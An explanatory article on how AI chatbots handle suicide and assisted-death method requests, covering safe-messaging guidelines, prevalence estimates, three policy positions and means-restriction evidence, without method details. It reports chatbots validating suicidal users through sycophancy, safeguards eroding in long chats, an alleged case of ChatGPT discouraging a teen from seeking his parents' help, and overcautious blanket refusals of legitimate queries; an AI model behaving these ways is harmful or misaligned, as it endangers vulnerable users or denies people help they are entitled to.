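# How AI systems and online platforms handle requests for suicide and assisted-death methods

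## What method information is and how people come to ask AI for it

Readers who are thinking about suicide, or worried about someone else, can call local emergency services or find a free helpline through Find A Helpline, an international directory.

People have long asked about suicide on search engines and internet forums, and they now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write their replies with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. Some of the people who ask are in crisis. Some are terminally ill and want to know what the law allows them. Others are nurses, novelists, students, or parents who have found something alarming on a child's phone. Their questions can be nearly identical, and a developer has to decide how the system should answer without knowing who is asking.

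### The basic terms

Method information is detail that would help a person carry out a suicide, such as how to do it, what to use, or how likely a method is to be fatal. A table ranking methods by how often they kill may look merely factual, but it is method information even in an academic journal, because a reader could use it to choose a method. A student who asks how many people died by suicide in Canada last year, or whether rates differ by age, is not asking for method information and can be answered fully with figures that health agencies publish. A direct request for instructions is a request for method information whatever reason the person gives.

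Encouragement is content that urges, praises or validates a decision to die, whether or not it describes a method. A chatbot that tells a lonely man his reasons for dying make sense has encouraged him without mentioning any method. A technical text can give method information without encouraging suicide, so a filter built to catch encouragement can easily miss method information, and vice versa.

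A disclosure is a user's statement that they are thinking of suicide, which is different from a request for a method. For example, a user who writes that they can't go on and wish they were dead has made a disclosure, even if they ask for nothing. A request for instructions that gives no reason is not a disclosure, though the user may still be thinking of suicide. Many users do both, in the same message or at different times.

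Regulated assisted dying is help to die given under a law that sets rules for eligibility, assessment and oversight. A woman with advanced cancer who asks whether she would qualify where she lives, and which doctor to approach, is asking about a legal procedure. An answer can explain the criteria, assessments and waiting periods without giving method information, but the boundary between procedural and method information is harder to draw when she asks what happens at the end of the process.

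### What the WHO guidelines advise, and for whom

Rules for talking about suicide in public, known as safe messaging, existed well before chatbots. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention produce an international version for the media. It first appeared in 2000, and the fourth edition, *Preventing suicide*, came out in 2023.

WHO asks journalists to tell readers where to find help, to correct myths, and to report on people who came through a suicidal crisis. It asks them not to romanticise suicide, present it as a solution to problems, reduce it to a single cause, or publish the details of suicide notes. WHO is most concerned about descriptions of the method, and its advice against them also covers product names, quantities and how the person obtained the means. An editor who decides that a method must appear should mention it once, in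 the middle of the story, in the most general terms possible.

The reason is imitation. Researchers call a rise in suicides after media reports the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel who dies by suicide. According to contemporary accounts, some readers copied him. WHO counts more than 100 studies of the link between reporting and suicide, most of them from high-income countries. It concludes that imitation is more likely when a story describes a method or place in detail, when coverage is prominent and repeated, and when the reader identifies with the person who died. Stories of recovery may instead reduce suicides, which is called the Papageno effect after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whose companions remind him of alternatives to suicide. The evidence for this effect is more recent.

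WHO's advice addresses a problem that broadcasters and newspapers have. A reporter writes one text for a large audience, some of whom are vulnerable, and cannot see who they are, ask how they are doing or adjust the next paragraph if the answer is bad. Much of the advice therefore concerns headlines, photographs, page position and repetition, which have no real counterpart in a private exchange. It is mainly for journalists, editors and photographers, and secondarily for other people who speak publicly about suicide. WHO also gives advice for digital media, on hyperlinks, comment sections and help pages, but says its approach rests on research into traditional media. For young people who talk about suicide online, it points to a separate set of guidelines called #chatsafe.

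Talking one-to-one with someone at risk of suicide takes different skills from reporting on suicide. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe how trained people ask directly whether the person is thinking of self-harm and has a plan. Together they write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The plan also covers means restriction, which is making lethal methods harder to reach. That seems hard to do without some discussion of what the person has at hand, a subject journalists should leave out. A helpline number at the end of an article does what WHO asks of the article, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that referring someone to a crisis line during a conversation does not amount to a safety plan.

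So the media guidelines give a chatbot a minimum standard, which is to supply no method and not to present death as an answer. They offer much less on what to say next, and clinicians do not fully agree about that either. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the psychiatrists and psychologists who rated its model's replies on suicide and other mental health matters agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

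### How a chatbot differs from a web page

A web page is the same for every visitor. If it leaves a question open, the visitor has to look elsewhere and may give up. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, explain a point again in simpler words, and fit the explanation to the age, health or circumstances the user has mentioned. These abilities make it useful for tasks such as tax forms, and they would make method information from a chatbot more usable than the same facts scattered over several sites. They also let a chatbot ask the user what happened today, which a web page can't do.

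Using a search engine is more like reading a web page than talking to a chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz note that search engines have shown a crisis number beside suicide-related queries for more than a decade, but that each exchange ends after one response. People return to chatbots, confide in them and form a bond with them.

Many chatbots also carry information forward within a conversation, and sometimes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a question that looks ordinary by itself can read quite differently after earlier signs of distress, which may have appeared in a separate conversation. A system without access to the earlier exchange would have only the ordinary question to go on. However, Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also carry delusional thinking across conversations and deepen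 dependence on the chatbot.

Chatbots also tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. One reason is that developers commonly train chatbots in part on human ratings. People score sample replies, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to predict those scores, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Because people tend to like being agreed with, this process favours agreeable replies. Sycophancy is an irritation in most conversations, but when a user writes that their family would be better off without them, an agreeable reply validates the thought, which is encouragement in the sense defined above. A skilled therapist instead acknowledges the pain and gently disputes the conclusion.

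Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble telling warm replies from clinically appropriate ones. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US crisis service Crisis Text Line, describes tests in which chatbots rated possible replies to a suicidal patient. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, including some that suicide experts considered clinically inappropriate. The reviewers note that judging a reply is a different task from writing one, so the result only hints at how chatbots themselves would reply. They are more worried about companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, whose makers design them to build emotional connection and keep users engaged. Those aims make it harder for a companion character to set limits.

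### How the conversation gets there

People can end up discussing suicide with the same chatbot they use for homework and recipes, without having looked for a mental health service. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts and then surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already receiving care. The reason respondents gave most often for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people.

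That answer matters because, in the interpersonal theory of suicide, the belief that one is a burden to others is one cause of the wish to die. If the theory is right, the people with the strongest motive to confide in AI include some of those at highest risk. The survey is consistent with this but does not prove it. Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI, and more AI behaviour that facilitated harm, than those who had not. Everyone in the sample had already used AI for support, so the study cannot show how common the pattern is among people with suicidal thoughts in general. It also relies on what participants remembered and chose to report.

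Young people often tell no one that they use chatbots for mental health advice. In the US survey published as *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of adolescents and young adults said they had asked a chatbot for such advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. These figures cover mental health advice in general, not just conversations about suicide.

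People do not always state their intent. Zuromski and colleagues describe adolescents' disclosures as often indirect, ambiguous and spread over many messages, and report that chatbots respond markedly worse to these than to explicit statements. A request for method information may follow weeks of confiding, or it may come from someone who has confided nothing and be indistinguishable from a novelist's request.

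### Developer, app maker, platform and user

Several parties shape the reply a person sees. The model developer trains the language model, and its choices about training data and which behaviour to reward determine what the model tends to answer or decline. The app maker builds the product around the model, including the interface, the age limit, the filters and the banner with a crisis number. One company often does both jobs, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT.

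But developers also sell or give their models to others. A company can pay to use a model through a programming interface (API), without the safeguards that the developer adds to its own app. The companion or tutoring app it builds may have a different name and different protections, or none. Meta, for example, provides a safety model, Llama Guard, alongside its Llama models. Llama Guard has a category for suicide and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz record that outside developers who build on Llama decide whether to switch such protections on. Testing a model through an API is therefore different from testing a consumer app, and *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the two routes for this reason.

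A platform, such as a forum or a social network, hosts what its users write and decides what to remove, what to recommend and whom to ban. A chatbot's maker, by contrast, deals with text that its own system has just written. Search engines mostly lead people to pages that others publish. The user may be a doctor, a fourteen-year-old, or someone lying about being eighteen. Courts are now considering how far each of these parties is responsible for a death, in cases such as the one that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, have brought against OpenAI.

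### How many people

The most cited figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the share amounted to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two percentages use different units and criteria, so their ratio is not meaningful.

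OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in ChatGPT traffic. It said the analysis was initial and might change significantly as its definitions and methods developed.

The main difficulty is that the signs OpenAI was trying to count are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every million users show these signs in a week, and that a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Those 999 false alarms would bring the reported rate to 0.19%, and more than half of the flags would be wrong. Halving the false-alarm rate would lower the reported rate to 0.14%, even though nothing had changed among the users. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.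 Its announcement gives no error rates for the detector, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate.

The 0.15% figure also undercounts in some ways. It covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint, and because it is weekly, it misses people whose crisis fell in another week. It covers only ChatGPT, and it cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse, since suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service of this size will have many users who have them. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

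No newer estimate seems to have replaced it. When OpenAI described further safety changes in May 2026, it called such cases uncommon but gave no rate, and in November 2026 Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15%. Estimates from other sources are hard to compare with it. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, found that published figures on mental health conversations differ sharply, perhaps because the people who produce them count different things. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, they propose reporting crisis conversations, clinical help-seeking and general emotional use separately.

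Even that scheme would not isolate requests for method information, and neither does OpenAI's figure. The figure includes people who disclosed a plan but never asked how to carry it out, and it can miss people who asked about methods without disclosing anything.

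## Three views of what an AI system should do

Most people who have considered how a chatbot should answer requests for suicide or assisted-death methods hold one of three views. Some would withhold the information from everyone, whatever the reason for asking. Others would also withhold it, but they object to a reply that only refuses and gives a helpline number, because they think the rest of the conversation matters at least as much. A smaller and more mixed group thinks competent adults should be able to get accurate information even on this subject.

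An AI system can withhold the method and still keep talking with the person, and several organisations ask for both. The disagreement with people who would give adults this information is more fundamental, because some of them reject the idea that an adult's wish to die is always something to prevent.

### Withholding method information from everyone

The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, says in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that AI systems should share nothing about methods of self-harm, even in role play or hypotheticals, and should redirect the user to real-world help every time. The letter is about young people, but Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts, makes the same demand without an age limit in an interview by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For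 Suicidal Patients* (2025). In the UK, Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) warns that safeguards can weaken during long conversations and let information about methods through.

Some bereaved parents have taken the issue to the US Congress. Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide at 16, told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from going to his parents for help (WBHM, *Their teenage sons died by suicide*). The family's lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot at times gave Adam information about methods (Farrant, Euronews, 2026). In April 2026, a group of families who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees (Axios, *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, 2026). The families want strict safeguards for chatbots in general, but a ban on method information would address one of the Raines' main complaints.

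The case for the rule starts from the claim that suicidal crises often pass. Whiteside describes an acute crisis as a kind of tunnel vision in which the person wants relief and sees only one way to get it. They do not realise that they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. If that is right, answering a request for methods during a crisis may help someone act on a wish that would have passed within days.

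Supporters add that the method affects whether a person survives an attempt, so keeping someone away from a more lethal method can save their life even if they still make an attempt. Whiteside counts reducing access to a person's preferred method among the most effective ways to prevent suicide. Means restriction concerns physical access, though, and whether the same reasoning applies to information depends on the evidence in the next section.

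An AI system also doesn't know who is asking. Saltz and Leibowicz write in the Partnership on AI primer that past suicide attempts and past self-injury are the best indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. Clinicians who do have it still predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Asking people directly is of limited help. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal cites a study in which half of the people who died by suicide had, in the week before their death, denied that they were considering it. A chatbot that answered everyone who seemed safe would therefore answer some people who were at risk.

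Finally, wrongly helping someone can do far more harm than wrongly refusing them. A researcher whom the chatbot wrongly refuses loses some time and can try a library or a colleague, while a person in crisis whom it wrongly helps may die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 people who ask for method information is in crisis, and that one in 1,000 of those people would die if the chatbot answered but live if it refused. Answering 100,000 requests would then lead to one death. Refusing them all would inconvenience 99,000 people, and if each lost an hour, the total would be about eleven years. Many would say that small inconveniences to thousands of people cannot add up to a death. Even someone willing to add them up would probably choose to refuse, since the person who died might have had fifty years to live.

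But the calculation assumes that lost time is the only harm from refusing. If refusals also led to one extra death per 100,000 requests, for example because people in crisis felt rejected and gave up on getting help, the advantage would be gone.

The usual objection is that companies will refuse far too much. Mehrotra, a physician and public health professor at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that risk-averse lawyers might want a chatbot to decline anything containing the word "suicide", and said "that's not what we want". Older systems provide some evidence for this worry. *The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI tools in early 2024 with ten suicide-related queries, each asked three times. Most replies were kind, but only 24% gave a crisis number and 4% used anything from proven suicide-prevention techniques. The researchers concluded that boilerplate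 replies put corporate liability before public health.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it covers only methods. A chatbot can follow it and still give national statistics, explain warning signs, or help a mother work out what to say to her son. That answers most of the objection, but the rule still doesn't help a toxicologist who asks about the method itself. Defenders have to accept this drawback and argue that the rule is justified despite it.

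Critics also point out that the information is available elsewhere. Defenders of refusal reply that finding it takes time and effort, and that if crises pass, delay is valuable in itself. This argument is weaker if a refusal causes little delay, as may be the case for someone who already has a search engine open.

### Refusing the method and staying in the conversation

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, attended by more than 50 people, including AI company staff, clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal. One of the primer's working assumptions is that cutting off a conversation in which the system could have helped may itself be a harm, because it effectively abandons the user in a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz do not dispute refusing to give method information, but they question the habit of treating a refusal and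 a phone number as a complete response.

The argument depends partly on who is likely to be using the chatbot. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some people in crisis have never heard of a helpline, and others avoid calling one because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. A chatbot may be the only thing these people are willing to talk to. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who confided only in ChatGPT and later died.

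It also depends on what good crisis care involves. The primer describes risk as a range, from self-harm without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, to active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent and an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. A system that labels someone once and reacts to the label will miss these changes, and it can't detect any that happen after it ends the chat.

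Clinicians build a safety plan from the patient's own answers, and the primer pairs this with strengthening protective factors, such as reasons for living, ties to family and friends, and ways of coping. A chatbot could ask about all of these without giving any information about methods. Means restriction is the hardest part, because the Jed Foundation wants chatbots to avoid discussing methods but also to walk young people through safety plans, which normally cover them. A chatbot could reconcile the two by helping users put distance between themselves and something they have already mentioned, without adding any facts about it.

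A warm handoff is a referral in which the helper personally connects someone to a higher level of care, as when a family doctor walks a patient over to meet a counsellor. The primer cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety which found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral. Displaying a phone number is closer to an electronic referral. The primer raises the question of whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff at all, and reports that no known company was connecting suicidal users directly to a person in early 2026. Workshop participants called this a core design problem that remains largely unsolved.

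Several proposals would have AI systems connect people at risk to human help. The Jed Foundation suggests one-tap cards that connect a young person to a parent, a counsellor or a crisis line, and a follow-up message one to three days later. Whiteside wants the chatbot to try to get the person through the next ten minutes, connect them to 988, the US crisis line, and offer calming steps during the call. It would push harder towards human contact as distress rises and keep reminding the person that it is a machine. Freedenthal wants AI companies to employ permanent teams of mental health professionals who can take over. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, suicide-prevention bodies pressed for an adequately funded handoff to a trained person, according to Inflection Weekly's *Issue #007* (2026).

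One person consulted for the primer raised a more modest idea, asking whether chatbots could act as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers are members of the public trained in "question, persuade, refer", a method for asking someone about suicide, persuading them to accept help and directing them to it. They are not expected to provide treatment. This role seems to suit chatbots better than that of "therapist", since it involves a short list of behaviours that a company could train and test.

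Freedenthal argues that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and stigma, and that a person who has found the courage to tell someone, even a machine, will feel rejected if it refuses to discuss it. She describes a woman who showed ChatGPT her suicide note. ChatGPT disputed her reasons one by one, using what she had said in earlier chats, and the woman credits that reply with keeping her alive. Freedenthal acknowledges that such stories are anecdotes. They also come only from people who survived, so they cannot show how often the same kind of conversation goes badly.

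Van Meter and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of early 2024 how a depressed person could think more positively, and it gave a detailed plan based on established therapy. When they changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it replied that it was not equipped to help and told them to talk to someone, so the person in more danger got less help. Current models may well behave differently, but this small example explains why clinicians distrust filters that react to a single word.

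The main objection to keeping a suicidal person talking is that these systems are most likely to fail in conversation. Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, thinks chatbots should be "contraindicated for suicidal patients" because their tendency to validate can strengthen self-destructive thoughts and turn impulses into action. Samaritans and the Jed Foundation both say that safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the Raines allege that months of confiding in ChatGPT harmed their son.

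Freedenthal would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if its makers can train it not to enable, assist or encourage suicide. Whiteside thinks the chat should aim to get the user talking to a person, and that it succeeds when that happens and the chat ends. Both answers concede a good deal to Frances, because they make the case for staying in the conversation depend on how well a particular system behaves over a long exchange. A developer whose model cannot behave reliably for that long has a reason to keep the conversation short and hand the user off quickly. But some users do not want a handoff, and Partnership on AI, in a follow-up to the primer, lists what to do then among the unsolved problems.

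### Giving competent adults accurate information

People who want AI systems to answer more of these questions have different reasons. Some claim a right to die, some defend adults' freedom to read and ask what they like, and some need facts for their work. An argument for answering a toxicologist does not justify answering a healthy thirty-year-old who wants to die.

Exit International, a nonprofit founded by the Australian doctor Philip Nitschke, makes the boldest claim. Nitschke became involved in the 1990s, when Australia's Northern Territory briefly allowed voluntary euthanasia for terminally ill patients, and has since come to think that neither illness nor a doctor's approval should matter. In Farrant's interview, he argues that it is strange to forbid helping with suicide when suicide itself is not a crime, and says, "It should be your decision if you're of sound mind." He accepts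 that handing someone a physical object for use in a suicide would be assisting it, but says that passing on information would not.

Anyone who accepts all of this could conclude that a chatbot should not withhold method information from a competent adult. But the distinction between information and assistance is weaker for a chatbot than for a book, because tailoring answers to one user is much closer to a human assistant's work than to an author's.

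The more common objection concerns the words "of sound mind". To have mental capacity for a decision, a person must be able to understand and weigh the relevant information. For most decisions, an assessor can check this by describing the options, such as two treatments. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity decisions to end ones own life* (2025) argues that this method fails when one option is not living, because nobody can experience not living, so nobody can describe it in the usual way. Psychiatrists raise a more practical problem. In *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death*, Wilson Jones (2026) draws on three decades of work with seriously ill patients to argue that depression, hopelessness and the sense of being a burden can change dramatically while the illness stays the same. She cites estimates of major depression among terminally ill patients from 25% to 77%,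 a range so wide that it mainly shows how hard depression is to measure in people who are dying.

Nitschke replies that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own preconceptions. He proposes that an AI avatar should interview the person and decide whether they have capacity. Early versions exist, but nobody has independently validated them, and he says he has found no psychiatrist who thinks it is a good idea. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automation, objected in 2021 that such a system would be a black box and could entrench existing biases. Inconsistency among psychiatrists is a reason for caution about any single assessment, but it does not show that a machine can do better. An ordinary chatbot answering an anonymous user makes no assessment.

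He also rejects the charge that some people would die too soon, saying in proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) that an informed, rational decision by a mentally competent adult "can never be premature". Yet his proposed AI test would require people without a serious physical illness to be over 50, so that they have had "significant life experience". Right To Life UK, which opposes assisted dying, describes the movement he leads as claiming the right for anyone of sound mind over 18. The higher age limit in his test seems hard to reconcile with his claim that a competent adult's decision can never be premature.

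Campaigners for regulated assisted dying want something much narrower. Denton (2026), the founder of Go Gentle Australia, told Australia's National Press Club that at least 10,000 dying Australians had used the country's assisted-dying laws in seven years. He said that about a third of those who complete the application never go through with it, some because they lose capacity, but most because knowing they have the choice is enough. Denton is describing a reform he fought for, but his point matters for chatbots because it suggests that knowing about a lawful option can comfort someone who never uses it. Knowing about the procedure and their eligibility helps these people, and neither is method information. The argument doesn't support giving methods to people outside the legal process, which Exit International's position would allow.

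The free-expression argument is that adults may lawfully read about disturbing subjects and a company should not decide which facts they can handle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come close to this view. Freedenthal quotes him saying that the company wants to "treat our adult users like adults", with as much freedom as possible short of causing harm. That exception leaves open whether an AI system should provide information about methods. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that people feel an urgent need to blame something after a suicide, and that the target has moved from cyberbullying to social media, to Amazon and now to generative AI. This is a fair warning against reading a cause into every chat log. It does less to justify answering requests for methods, because we can know that a piece of information would make an attempt more dangerous without knowing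 why a particular person died.

Professionals have the least controversial claim to information about methods, and it does not depend on a theory of rights. Poison specialists, coroners and researchers sometimes need this information to treat patients, investigate deaths or prevent suicides. Much professional work does not require such detail, and when Van Meter and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best ways to help a suicidal person, it gave sound, evidence-based answers. But they also tested a version of GPT-4 open only to employees of a health institution, and it answered almost every query with the same short apology, even though the login had already established that the user was staff. It may be sensible to give professionals access through an employer that can vouch for them, since a public chatbot cannot check what its users say about their jobs.

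### The disability-rights objection

Many disability organisations object to the idea that some suicides are more reasonable than others. They usually raise this objection against assisted-dying law, but it also applies to any system that decides which people who want to die it should protect and which it should help to die.

*Assisted Suicide Laws Treat Disabled People Unfairly*, by the US group Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), argues that these laws make the response to a wish to die depend on disability. When someone says they want to die, others generally treat it as a crisis and may offer mental health care. But if the person has a qualifying illness, the law in some states lets a doctor help them die, and anyone ill enough to qualify is disabled in the legal sense. DREDF says its objection is not religious, and it regards the difference in treatment as a problem under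 US anti-discrimination law.

DREDF then lists the five leading reasons for wanting assisted death recorded in Oregon, where it has been legal for more than 25 years: losing control, being unable to do enjoyable things, losing dignity, losing control of one's body, and feeling like a burden. Pain is not among them. DREDF argues that home care, personal assistance, accessible housing and treatment can often help with these problems, and that someone who cannot get such support is being offered a "fake" choice. It adds that people who have recently become disabled may feel hopeless for months and later be glad to be alive. Doctors may not be a reliable check, because in one survey more than eight in ten believed that disabled people have a lower quality of life.

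In *Why the Terminally Ill Adults bill does affect Disabled people* (2025), Disability Rights UK expresses the same fear that others value disabled lives unequally, and worries about making suicide seem normal. Not Dead Yet, a grassroots group that calls assisted suicide a deadly form of discrimination, names both clinical algorithms and suicide prevention as areas where disabled patients face unequal treatment in *NDY Submits Public Comment On Proposed ACA Rule 1557 Change*. A chatbot could easily make the distinction these groups object to. If two users wrote that they could not go on, it might offer one a safety plan but sympathetically discuss the other's reasons for dying because she had mentioned a wheelchair.

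Supporters of regulated assisted dying reply that they are concerned with dying, not disability. Denton tells of Margaret Radmore, a nurse of 40 years with advancing bowel cancer, who had seen terrible deaths and chose not to have one. On this view, treating her decision as a symptom would have been disrespectful. Nitschke can reply instead that a right belonging to every competent adult singles out nobody. But his age condition raises the objection again, because a thirty-year-old with a serious physical illness could qualify when an otherwise similar healthy thirty-year-old could not.

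### The questions on which the views part

For people who would withhold method information, the most important factual question is whether it causes deaths. If people who are refused this information can find it just as easily elsewhere, withholding it saves few lives, and the disadvantages for other users matter more. Nitschke's position depends much less on this question. He considers the death of an informed, competent adult to be the exercise of a right, so proof that information leads to such deaths would not by itself change his mind, although proof that many of those who died were in a passing crisis should.

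Everyone's position would shift if systems could tell users apart. A chatbot that could recognise both a coroner and a person in danger would remove the best argument for treating all requests alike. Partnership on AI says that any assessment has little power to predict real-world suicide. Better models may not change that much if the limit is the unpredictability of suicide itself. Verifying a profession is easier than predicting a death, so access for professionals could improve even if risk prediction does not.

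A policy of refusal can fail in two ways. The model may still give out methods after a long conversation, as Samaritans fears. Even if it refuses every time, the user may just turn to a source with no safeguards. Tests can show fairly directly whether a chatbot refuses, but learning whether users turn to other sources requires evidence about what they do after the chat ends, which outsiders rarely have.

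Opinions about whether refusal does harm depend on the kind of refusal people have in mind. Freedenthal worries about chatbots that will not talk about suicide at all. That concern largely does not apply to a reply that declines to give one detail and then asks what happened today. Developers would therefore learn more from experiments comparing these two kinds of reply than from counting how often models refuse.

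The last disagreement is over whether assisted dying needs its own rule. Cohen (2026), in *Medical assistance in dying (MAID) for patients with terminal illnesses*, maintains that a medically assisted death in terminal illness is not suicide, which would make it a separate subject. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, in *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026), doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly. Clinicians use essentially the same tools to identify suicidal thoughts and a wish to hasten death, and respond to both in the same way at first. It also finds no defensible point in an illness for the state to stop trying to keep someone alive, whether at diagnosis, with six months left or with six days left.

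The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2025) says everyone considering death should have access to good suicide prevention, whether or not they are eligible for an assisted death. It rejects the idea that any category of people may be "better off dead". Samaritans takes no position on whether assisted dying is right or wrong, so an organisation can oppose method information in chatbots without settling that question. A chatbot could meet IASP's standard and still tell a woman with advanced cancer what the law allows, if it also asks why she wants to die and takes her answer as seriously as anyone else's.

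## Does access to method information lead to more deaths?

Information about suicide methods probably affects which method people use. The evidence that it raises the total number of suicides is weaker, and hardly any of it concerns chatbots. No one has run a controlled experiment on people at risk, which would be unethical, so the evidence comes from studies of what happens when a method becomes physically harder to reach and when the media describe one.

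### From reading to dying

For information to cause a death, a person at risk has to learn of a method or something new about it, use it in a suicide attempt, and die when they would otherwise have lived. The information might lead someone to make an attempt who would otherwise only have thought about it. It might not change the number of attempts but move people from a method they would probably have survived to one they would not. Or it might change only the method used by someone who would have died anyway.

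Researchers have tested effects on the choice of method most directly. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, a study of deaths before and after a celebrity's suicide, uses the term "cognitive availability" for how readily a particular method comes to a vulnerable person's mind, and suggests that media reports can increase it. Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011), in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, found substantial support for the idea that easy access influences which method people choose. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, cite a study in which 87% of people who had survived an attempt by a particular method said the media had influenced their choice of method. This doesn't show whether they would have made an attempt without the media.

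### When a method becomes harder to reach

The later steps are easier to study, because governments and local authorities sometimes make a method less accessible on a known date. Researchers can then treat the change as a natural experiment, comparing deaths before and after it, or between that area and one where nothing changed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 such studies in 32 countries.

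Some of the studies looked at physical safety measures at places where people had died. In the review that Steeg and colleagues rated most highly on this subject, deaths at the protected sites fell by 91% across 12 studies, with a plausible range of 73% to 97%. Some people may have gone elsewhere instead. One pooled analysis of seven studies estimated that deaths at other sites rose by 46%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% fall to more than a doubling. The reviewers reported no significant increase, but this doesn't show that there was none. Another review found a 44% rise at nearby sites, offset by an 86% fall at the protected ones. The reviews also drew heavily on the same few places, so agreement among ten reviews is much weaker evidence than ten independent findings would be.

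National bans on a group of hazardous products provide better evidence, because they affect a whole country and researchers can count suicides by every method. In the higher-quality studies, deaths by the method concerned fell by about 28% to 61%, and total suicides fell by 7% to 45%. The bans could not have reduced total suicides if everyone had switched to another method.

Some people who can't use one method switch to another, which is known as method substitution. When 13 countries made a household product safer, deaths involving that product fell in all of them, but deaths by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed level in three. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* attributes part of a rise in one method to restrictions on another. The rise was small compared with the fall in deaths by the restricted method, so the overall suicide rate still dropped markedly. The effect of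 substitution depends on how determined the person is and how likely they are to survive the alternative, so some people may survive because they switched.

The evidence is stronger for some restrictions than for others. For one widely studied group of laws, Steeg and colleagues found only small effects and serious weaknesses in method. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they excluded. Some of those reviews predate the register researchers now use. Apart from the evidence on product bans, almost all the evidence comes from high-income countries.

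### The further step from objects to information

These studies concern physical access. A safety measure at a site works on everybody, including people who already know what they intend to do there, while withholding information works only on people who don't already have it and won't find it elsewhere in time. The studies therefore support a claim about information only if we assume that lacking knowledge of a method is an obstacle comparable to lacking physical access to it.

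There is some reason to think that access to method information leads to more deaths. Retail limits on a product slow people down without stopping them, roughly as a chatbot's refusal does. After the UK introduced such limits on one product in 1998, five of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-harm with it fell, by 11% to 31%. The findings on deaths were mixed. Small obstacles can apparently change what people do in a crisis, but the evidence that they save lives is weaker than it is for complete bans.

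The restriction studies also support the assumption behind withholding information, that many people prevented from using one method do not go on to die by another. If they did, it would matter little whether a chatbot answered.

### When the media describe a method

Media studies come closer to the question because they look at the effects of what people have read or seen. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined 38 stories shown on US national television between 1973 and 1979. In the week after the broadcasts, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, compared with an expected 1,555, and the increase was larger when more networks carried the story. Suicides rose as much after general features about suicide as after news of a particular death, which suggests that details of a method were not the only cause.

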